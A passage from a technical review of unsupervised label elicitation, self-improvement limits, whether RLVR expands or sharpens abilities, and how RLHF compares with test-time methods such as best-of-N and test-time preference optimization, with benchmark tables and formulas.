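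When Wen and colleagues made all eight initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, because the search can revisit old labels. Starting with random labels for the whole pool, however, often left the search stuck. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two assistant responses is more helpful and harmless, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless it used the consistency rules.

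The best-known ICM results come from fine-tuning on the finished labels. On Alpaca, a model fine-tuned on ICM labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for one fine-tuned on human labels. When Wen and colleagues put the labels in the prompt instead, they used up to 160 examples. A prompt has room for only a limited number of examples, and *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of the work, notes that ICM doesn't work with long inputs.

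### Coherent labels and accurate labels

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, June 2026) reported a larger test in which the labels were used only in the prompt. The model had to answer as a particular group of people would. In GlobalOpinionQA, for example, it predicted the most common survey answer in each of 13 countries. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B labelled the examples with ICM, and the instruction-tuned version answered new questions with those examples in its prompt.

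| Dataset | Task | ICM labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Predict a country's most common answer | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | Predict the answer of US Democrats, Republicans or Independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | Choose the response that suits a type of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | Write an answer that represents a political group | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

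Without examples, the model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. ICM therefore gave about the same benefit as gold labels, although many of its labels were wrong. For Pakistan, only 72% of ICM's labels matched the survey.

One explanation is that the model can do well despite some wrong labels. To test this, Mahbub and colleagues changed ICM's labels at random until they had a set that was equally accurate but less coherent. ICM's own labels did better on all four datasets, and in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models and the four datasets. Wen and colleagues had found the same with a similar control on their own benchmarks, and they suspect that ICM's labels work better because the labels agree with the model's own understanding of the task.

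The size of the effect is less certain. Mahbub and colleagues report the advantage on GlobalOpinionQA as roughly eight points and write that the less coherent labels were no better than no examples. But in their detailed results, that control averages 67.0%, which is 4.7 points below ICM and 3.1 points above no examples. ICM and the control scored the same in one of the four rounds of testing. Coherence seems to matter when accuracy is equal, but accurate labels that don't fit together still help somewhat.

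Most of the smaller models gained less on GlobalOpinionQA, where only Llama-3.1-70B fully matched the gain from gold labels and most of the others achieved half to two thirds of it. With OLMo-3-7B, the weakest model, ICM examples lowered performance on three of the four datasets.

### Groups that gain less

The averages combine groups with very different results. On GlobalOpinionQA, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. On OpinionQA, predictions improved for Democrats and Republicans but not significantly for Independents, whose views are harder to infer from one another. On OvertonBench, the score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats, already 4.75 without examples, hardly changed.

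Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to a lack of text about some populations in the pretraining data. This fits the theory of Qiu and colleagues, in which coherence leads to accurate labels only if the pretrained model is a good guide to the true answers. The three countries with the lowest scores under ICM were Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. A lack of text may well explain Nigeria's score, but a shortage of English text about Britain seems an unlikely cause of its score.

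The results for these three countries improved with four human labels each. In each of the four rounds of testing, the researchers replaced ICM's least certain label with the true one and ran the search again.

| Country | Four least certain questions | Four random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% |
| Britain | 76% | 61% |

Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points. Some improvement was likely anyway, since the team had picked the countries with the lowest scores, but that doesn't explain the advantage over random questions. With this step, the method still needs no retraining, but it does need labels.

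### Random labels and a simple bootstrap

If examples help partly by showing the model what the task is, a much simpler method than ICM might do nearly as well. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this in January 2026 in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, using the datasets from the original ICM experiments. They measured how much of the gap between no examples and many gold-labelled examples each method closed:

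share of gap recovered = (method − no examples) / (gold labels − no examples)

If a model scores 50% without examples and 70% with gold labels, a method that reaches 66% recovers 80% of the gap.

Examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of it. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples. On the GSM8K task, where the model judges whether a solution is correct, its accuracy reached about 61% with random labels and about 68% with gold labels.

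The team closed most of the remaining gap by bootstrapping. The model first labels some inputs without examples. It then labels other inputs more accurately, using prompts that each contain eight of the first labelled inputs as examples. These better labels supply the examples for the final prompts. After each round, the program removes contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident in. This method recovered 83–100% of the gap. It resembles the unsupervised in-context learning of Gadetsky and colleagues but adds consistency rules.

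Coherence may still matter here, because choosing each label with others in the prompt tends to make the labels easier to predict from one another, even if no program calculates a coherence score. Qiu and colleagues show that a simple bootstrap approximates sampling from coherent sets of labels. But the experiments suggest that ICM's search, which can take hours for a few hundred examples, adds little on these benchmarks.

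On Alpaca, "as good as gold labels" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because gold labels added almost nothing to the effect of having an example at all. The survey questions that Mahbub and colleagues used are a harder test, because random labels there scored 61.4%, below the 63.9% without any examples. Random labels also hurt performance in a task from the original ICM experiments, in which the model guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

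Shrivastava and colleagues, including ICM co-inventor Fabien Roger, could not reproduce ICM's results on the two datasets they tried. They used the official code and settings that the original team had confirmed. The accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell sharply to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have required gold labels to identify it. Other researchers told them of similar problems. However, a member of the original team had replicated its findings with separate code and a different model, and Mahbub and colleagues later got the search to work on new datasets. ICM probably works under some conditions, but nobody has identified them.

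The original experiments had two faults, according to the critique. The prompts ended with a stray space, which made Llama predict a number instead of a word and probably lowered the scores of the simpler methods. More seriously, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the gold labels. Answers to a question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule required these four to be either all true or all false. Only one city can be the biggest, so they must all be false. ICM's high scores on TruthfulQA therefore relied on some information from the gold labels.

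### When the most obvious pattern is the wrong one

All of these benchmarks suit self-labelling, because the pools contain similar numbers of true and false claims, nearly every question has a definite answer, and the difference between true and false claims is the most noticeable pattern in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested the bootstrap without the consistency rules, as well as several linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. They did not test ICM, which they considered too expensive.

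In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt added that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. The more noticeable the irrelevant feature was to the model, the more the labels seemed to depend on it instead of correctness.

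Stating the task clearly did not always help. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all methods, including the bootstrap, gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The bootstrap did better when the prompt asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit. It was the only method whose labels matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity. No label-free method can discover an unstated personal preference, but this is a different difficulty because the prompt did say what to look for.

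The second test used unbalanced pools. The model had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after seeing a pool in which 99% or all of the sequences were safe, as on most real systems. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. None of the methods that learned from the pool scored above 0.75. A probe trained on a different, easy task with known answers reached 0.87 with Llama-3.1-70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

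For the third test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate ones to the opinions. If G stands for the scores on maths and P for those on opinions, their measure is

relative confidence = ½ · variance of G / variance of an equal mixture of G and P

This measure equals 50% when the two sets of scores have the same distribution and approaches 100% when only the maths scores vary. Every label-free method scored below 60%. The bootstrap separated right from wrong maths solutions well, but it also labelled political opinions true or false with high confidence.

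Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes and adding labelled data from an easier task. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. Without gold labels, someone relying on self-made labels would also have no direct way to notice these failures.

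## Whether a model can improve an answer without new information

Some of the methods described so far raised accuracy by ten points or more with no labels and no change to the weights. A simple argument suggests that this should be impossible:

1. A fixed model answering a fixed prompt has only the information in its weights and in the prompt.
2. Voting, revision and self-labelling add no information from outside.
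3. An answer can get better only if new information goes into it.
4. Therefore, these methods cannot make answers better.

The argument resembles the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let C be the correct answer, M everything in the weights and the prompt, and Y the answer that the system finally returns. If the system computes Y from M alone, then

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; M)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No matter how the system processes M, its answer can't reveal more about C than M does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that improvement without external feedback seems at first to conflict with this theorem.

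### What comes from outside

The first premise is nearly true. Sampling also uses random numbers, which are in neither the weights nor the prompt, but they carry no information about the correct answer and only vary the model's output.

Methods that use no human labels often still give the model new information. Self-Refine's prompts contain worked examples, the revision prompt in the satisfiability experiment included a suggested procedure, and ICM uses consistency rules and a pool of unlabelled questions that shows the model what the task looks like. People supplied all of this, so it may explain part of the gain.

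It can't explain why majority voting raised the score on MATH500 by nearly ten points, when the vote-counting program added only a rule for comparing final answers. The third premise must therefore be wrong.

### Information and computation

The data-processing inequality limits how good an answer can be, but a model doesn't necessarily reach that limit in one pass. Suppose a prompt asks for the two prime factors of 8,051. The number determines its factors, 83 and 97, so no information is missing. A model has to search for them, but it can check any pair with one multiplication. If it guesses the right pair 5% of the time and multiplies reliably, it will find the answer within 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time.

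*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives two larger examples. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms without observing anything, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game and a simple learning algorithm. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence at once, so it implies that neither process creates much information. But computation can increase the information usable by an observer with limited computing power, under the measure defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020).

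*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) casts doubt on self-improvement but still argues that more computation can improve access to what fixed data already imply. It also argues that a fixed computation can't create information about the outside world.

However, AlphaZero always had a correct check, because the rules of a game determine who has won. A language model that checks its own answer to a history question has only its own judgment, so the comparison with AlphaZero is limited.

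### The generation-verification gap

Generating more answers helps only if something can separate the good ones from the bad. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a model can do this for its own answers. Its generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after filtering, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

For a single question, let p be the share of sampled answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

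gap = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

If 30% of the answers are right and the check accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers rises to 46%, a gap of 16 points. The gap is zero if the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong ones at a higher rate. It is also zero if none of the answers are right, however good the check is.

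Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model then checked each of its own answers once, for instance by reasoning about it and scoring it from 1 to 10. The table shows results for Qwen2 on 288 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

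| Model | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku but did not help the smaller ones. For filtering to help, a model must be able to check a completed Sudoku, even though the check is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudokus. With some checking methods, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model checked another's answers, a stronger checker increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because the generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

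These gaps may be slightly larger than a user without labels would get, because the team reported results at the best-performing cut-offs for accepting an answer, and finding those cut-offs requires gold labels.

The factual questions had almost no gap, and the team's explanation was that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. When they later trained the models on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the correct answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

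The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answer to be checked, while Song and colleagues had the model check its own answers. If a model can recognise the right answer but never generates it, p is zero and filtering can't help.

### Sharpening and coverage

Huang and colleagues turned this condition into a theorem. They describe self-improvement as sharpening the model towards answers it scores highly. Their simplest score is the log-probability of the whole answer, which a model can compute for any given answer in one pass. The model's weights determine which answer scores highest, but finding that answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model.

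Call that answer y*. If each sample has a probability p of being y*, then N samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, a program needs about 300 samples when p is 1%, and about 3 million when p is one in a million. The number grows in proportion to 1/p, so Huang and colleagues measure coverage with

C = average of 1 / π(y* | x) over prompts x

A low C means good coverage, but a few hard prompts can dominate C. For example, if y* has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501.

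The main theorem concerns a training method that samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model on the results. It makes these assumptions:

- The training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts on which the model will be judged.
- The set of models that training can reach, Π, includes one that reproduces the distribution of best-of-N answers.
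- C is small enough for the required sampling to be practical.

The goal is a model that gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on at least a share 1 − ε of prompts. With probability at least 1 − ρ, training succeeds with a total number of samples of order

C · log(|Π| / ρ) · log(1 / δ) / (δε²)

where |Π| is the number of models in the set. Doubling C doubles the samples needed, and halving the share of prompts on which the model may fail quadruples them. Huang and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For some sets of models, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C, but only under further assumptions, such as a clear lead for y* over the next most probable answer.

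Once y* has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so always choosing the most likely token produces y* in a single pass. Training therefore does the search once, while best-of-N repeats it for every query.

The theorem guarantees progress towards the most probable answer, which may not be correct. In the team's experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat a single sample at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. But taking the most likely token at each step, which uses less compute, did at least as well when the model was poor at the task or when the most probable answer was short and skipped the reasoning.

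The 50 samples nearly always included a correct answer, but four of the six main tasks were yes/no or multiple-choice questions, where guessing would often produce one too. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who someone married, and the samples included a correct answer much less often. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were sampled 1,000 times on each of about 1,700 questions. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong.

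For 9% of the questions, a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations ranked a correct answer that the model had never generated above all the wrong ones. Using the classifier to choose among the samples improved accuracy by 12% relative to taking the most likely token at each step. Accuracy would have improved by another 40% if the missing answers had been among the samples. The classifier needed labelled answers, so the method isn't label-free, but it shows that a model's weights can contain an answer that sampling almost never finds.

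### Preferences and errors that no search can fix

The original argument is right that a system can't work out something its weights and prompt don't imply. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems, counting the one that mentioned the sun as better. They didn't tell the model this rule, so ICM did no better than guessing.

A more elaborate search would not have helped. One person might always prefer the poem that mentions the sun, while another always prefers the other poem in the pair. A label-free method receives the same poems and the same question from both people, so it has no basis for treating them differently. If its labels agree with the first person 70% of the time, they agree with the second 30% of the time, and the average is always 50%. Even if the search found this difference between the poems, it couldn't determine which one a person prefers. Someone has to supply that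 information, as a label or an instruction. Wen and colleagues accept that their method still needs human input, such as a description of the task or a constitution (a written set of principles).

A confidently held error is a different problem, because a correct answer exists and may appear among the samples. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a treaty 80% of the time and the right date 20% of the time. When it checks its answers, it accepts the wrong date 90% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Keeping only the accepted answers then lowers accuracy from 20% to about 8%. Voting and the power distribution would also favour the wrong date.

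Davidson and colleagues produced a related failure by training models on a fact and then on a changed version of it, without any training data stating that the old answer was no longer true. The models gave the new answer when asked the question but still accepted the old one as correct if someone proposed it, so checking whether each answer was correct couldn't tell them which to choose.

A model can correct some confident errors if they conflict with something else it can work out. For example, if it factors a number incorrectly, it can find the error by multiplying the factors. But a wrong date may not conflict with anything else in the model's weights, in which case the model can correct it only with outside information.

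### Whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses outside information, because a program checks each answer. But researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or mostly makes them more reliable at using the ones they have. If it mostly improves reliability, sampling from the model before RLVR training could in principle recover much of the gain.

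The main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose there are two problems, A and B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model far more reliable on a single attempt, but it also eliminates the rare correct answers to B.

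*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

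Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems it rarely got right, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern was similar for programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. The trained models' solutions were also fairly probable under the base model, although that analysis covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, which suggests it had learned something new.

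*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) supports this view, arguing that without outside exploration, training mainly reweights answers that the model already samples.

Other researchers dispute what a fall in pass@k means. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), too much training on problems that a model already solves can lower pass@256 even if the model is learning to solve others. During training, the model began to solve some problems that it could not solve at the start. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, so this training may partly have raised small chances of success that the model already had.

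The stage at which reinforcement learning starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it did no more than sharpen a model that had already trained on correct solutions to the same questions. When it was run directly on a pretraining checkpoint, it improved both pass@1 and pass@32. Many of the reversals Yue and colleagues observed came at values of k above 32, so the pass@32 gain is weaker evidence of expansion than a gain at k = 256 would be.

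Two smaller studies from November 2026 conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities, but pass@k fell in one and rose in the other. *What Broke & Why* reports that pass@64 for Qwen3-14B fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 training checkpoints. On GSM8K, its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They call this sharpening because the model could already solve nearly all the problems, but by the pass@k test, the rise in pass@256 is a slight expansion.

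Pass@k alone can't show whether a model has learned something new. Talwar and colleagues raised it on MATH500 by mildly sharpening a model without an answer key. The softmax also gives every token some probability, so a base model could produce any solution given enough attempts. Whether a solution counts as "new" therefore depends on the choice of k, which has no natural limit.

Two more papers from November 2026 try to explain the conflicting results. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that a model's internal representations barely change during RLVR, so the training helps most on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what the model can solve, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones. Pass@k can therefore rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little, and fall on the tasks used most in training.

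*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on whether the starting model can sometimes produce a complete solution and whether it has learned the individual steps. In its experiments on synthetic tasks, rewarding correct final answers helped only models that already succeeded occasionally. Some models had learned the steps but could not combine them. After training on examples that combined the steps, these models began to find complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

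## Comparison with RLHF

RLHF and test-time refinement can optimize the same objective, but only RLHF changes the model's weights. That objective has an exact solution, which developers can approximate by training a model or by searching among a fixed model's answers. Human preferences affect the solution through the reward function.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen starting model, π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

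π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why π* is the best possible policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

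Z(x) does not depend on the model being trained, so training can change only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

In the example about the colour of the sky, π₀ gave answer A a probability of 0.6, and the rewards were 1.4 for A and −0.6 for B. At β = 1, A's weight is 0.6 × e^1.4 = 2.43 and B's is 0.4 × e^−0.6 = 0.22, so the best policy gives A a probability of 91.7%. At β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 730 million to one.

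As with the power distribution, nobody can compute the sum Z(x) for real answers. DPO avoids the problem because Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt and cancels when the loss compares them. Reinforcement learning avoids it by gradually adjusting the weights to bring the model closer to π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior belief about what a good answer looks like and the reward as evidence that updates it. In this view, training is only one way to approximate π*, and statisticians have other methods that sample from such a distribution without fitting a model to it.

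*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo, one of these methods, to agents, which are models that act in several steps. As in Power-SMC, the program keeps and duplicates the most promising runs, but it judges them by estimating how much reward each can still earn. The estimates come from a helper model that Hwang and colleagues trained on the agent's earlier runs and their rewards, while the agent's own weights stay fixed. If the estimates were exactly right, the results would approach π* as the number of runs grew. But the helper predicts the average future reward, while exact sampling needs an average of exponentiated rewards, so the match is only approximate. In simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting, the method outperformed training with GRPO once the program used enough computation per task.

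### Using the model's own probability as the reward

The formula for π* works with any reward. Talwar and colleagues chose

r(x, y) = β(α − 1) · log π₀(y | x)

which rewards an answer for being probable under the starting model. Then exp(r / β) equals π₀(y | x)^(α − 1), and multiplying by π₀(y | x) gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^α / Σ π₀(y′ | x)^α, summed over all answers y′

This is the power distribution, so sharpening a model is the same optimisation problem as RLHF, with the model's own probabilities in place of human preferences. Talwar and colleagues used this result to build Power-RLOO.

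The two rewards can lead to opposite results. At α = 4, the power distribution raises the probability of answer A from 60% to 83.5%. If the labellers had preferred B, so that the rewards for A and B were swapped, RLHF at β = 1 would have given B a probability of 83%. The power distribution would still give B only 16.5%, because it does not use the labellers' choice.

Methods can thus differ in whose judgment defines the reward and in when the work happens:

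| | Human preferences define the reward | The model's own probabilities define it |
|---|---|---|
| Work happens in training | RLHF, DPO | Power-RLOO |
| Work happens for each query | Best-of-N with a reward model, test-time preference optimization | Power samplers, best-of-N by log-probability |

### Best-of-N with a reward model

The simplest test-time counterpart of RLHF is best-of-N sampling scored by a reward model. In the sky example, best-of-N returns B only if all N samples are B, so A's probability is 1 − 0.4ᴺ. With three samples this is 93.6%, close to RLHF's target of 91.7% at β = 1.

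However, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If A's reward were 0.01 higher than B's, RLHF at β = 1 would leave A's probability at about 60%, while best-of-3 would return A 93.6% of the time. Best-of-N therefore acts on small differences in reward as strongly as on large ones, even where the reward model's ranking is barely more accurate than chance.

Many papers state that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model equals log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is, but the formula gives 3.17 for N = 64. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the samples almost never repeat, as with long texts.

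The bound matters because a small KL divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its other abilities. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-N reached a given win rate with no more KL divergence than reinforcement learning. They also proved that best-of-N wins against a single sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, as scored by the reward. This limit is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64, so most of the possible gain in win rate comes from the first few samples.

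Moving far from what the model usually writes is much harder with best-of-N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-N with the best policy within a KL limit of Δ and sets N to e^Δ, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the limit. By the bound above, a KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples per query, while a trained model that has moved that far needs only one.

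### Over-optimising the reward model

Searching for answers with high reward model scores also finds bad answers that the model scores highly by mistake. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes the effect on best-of-N, where the reward model's score keeps rising as N grows while the real quality of the answers can fall.

Suppose 69% of a model's answers are mediocre and score 0, 30% are good and score 1, and 1% are confident nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores 2.

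| N | Average score | Good answer returned | Nonsense returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 73% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 1.47 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 1.92 | 8% | 92% |

Users would be better off with 16 samples than with 256, even though 256 gives the best score. Finding the right N therefore requires another measure of quality, such as people's judgments of the returned answers.

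RLHF has the same weakness. With these numbers, 5% of π*'s outputs are nonsense at β = 1 and 83% at β = 0.2. Lowering β, like raising N, optimizes more strongly for the reward model's score. In RLHF, developers choose the strength of this optimization once for all queries, whereas at test time they can choose it for each query.

A test-time program can also discount very high scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses how much true reward a method loses with a limited number of samples, and looks for a compromise between an optimistic rule that accepts high scores and a pessimistic rule that discounts them. Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier proof that ordinary best-of-N loses more true reward than necessary and that a suitably pessimistic rule avoids this excess loss.

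### Test-time preference optimization

Test-time preference optimization uses the reward model's scores to guide revisions as well as to choose among answers. For a query such as "How do you get water in the desert?", the method of Li and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model samples five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program puts the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers into a prompt. The model explains why one is better, for example because it describes several ways to find water while the other oversimplifies.
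3. The model turns this comparison into instructions, such as adding more examples and mentioning each method's limitations.
4. Following the instructions, the model writes five new answers, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The program picks the best and worst of all the answers so far and returns to step 2. After two rounds, it returns the answer with the highest score.

The reward model outputs only scores, so the language model has to infer the reasons for them. These inferences seem useful, since scores rose less from the second round on when the model revised its best answer without a bad one for contrast. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, test-time preference optimization, which samples 15 answers in all, beat best-of-30 in 65.2% of cases and best-of-60 in 57.5%.

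Li and colleagues compared the loop with DPO, using the same reward model for both. The starting model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with instruction tuning but no preference training. The table also includes Meta's fully trained version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often, as a percentage, a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

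| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 61.8 |
| With DPO | 50.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 63.4 |
| With the test-time loop | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 71.2 |
| With a longer loop (five rounds of 20 answers) | 77.5 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 66.4 |

On Arena-Hard, DPO gained 6.3 points and the loop gained 25.6. With a different reward model, the loop reached 70.5%.

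The comparison controls for the reward model but not for the computation used on each query. The loop returned the best of 15 answers, while the DPO model answered once. A fairer test would also let the reward model choose among 15 answers from the DPO model. Answer length also seems to explain much of the loop's lead on AlpacaEval 2, which fell from 17.4 points to 0.7 after adjustment for length. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and critiques that ask for more examples and detail produce them. The Arena-Hard figures have no such adjustment, so length may also explain part of the 19-point lead there. The gain on MATH500 is harder to attribute to length, because those problems have correct answers.

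The team also measured helpfulness and safety on two other datasets, using the reward model whose scores the loop was optimising. Higher scores show that the search worked, but they can't reveal over-optimisation.

The loop failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose revised answers scored lower with each round. The program keeps earlier answers, so it could still have returned the best of the first five, but the critiques no longer helped. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be good at following instructions to use this kind of feedback.

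### Combining several answers

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the strengths of several answers. The method gives the model its four highest-scoring answers and asks it to analyse the merits of each, then write a new answer that combines them. A critique of the new answer leads to four revisions, and the reward model chooses the best four answers for the next round. The method is named after attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input, but here the "weights" are a written analysis.

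They repeated the DPO comparison with compressed versions of the 70-billion-parameter models and a newer edition of Arena-Hard:

| Model | Arena-Hard 2 | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 22.0 |
| With DPO | 6.3 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 25.8 |
| Test-time preference optimization, five rounds | 6.0 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 32.0 |
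| Textual self-attention network, five rounds | 8.5 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6.8 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

Test-time preference optimization again beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MATH500, this time even after the adjustment for length, but scored slightly lower on Arena-Hard 2. Its large lead on the original Arena-Hard therefore doesn't hold on every version of the test. All the scores are far lower than those Li and colleagues reported, even on MATH500, so compression or differences in the set-up may have affected the ranking.

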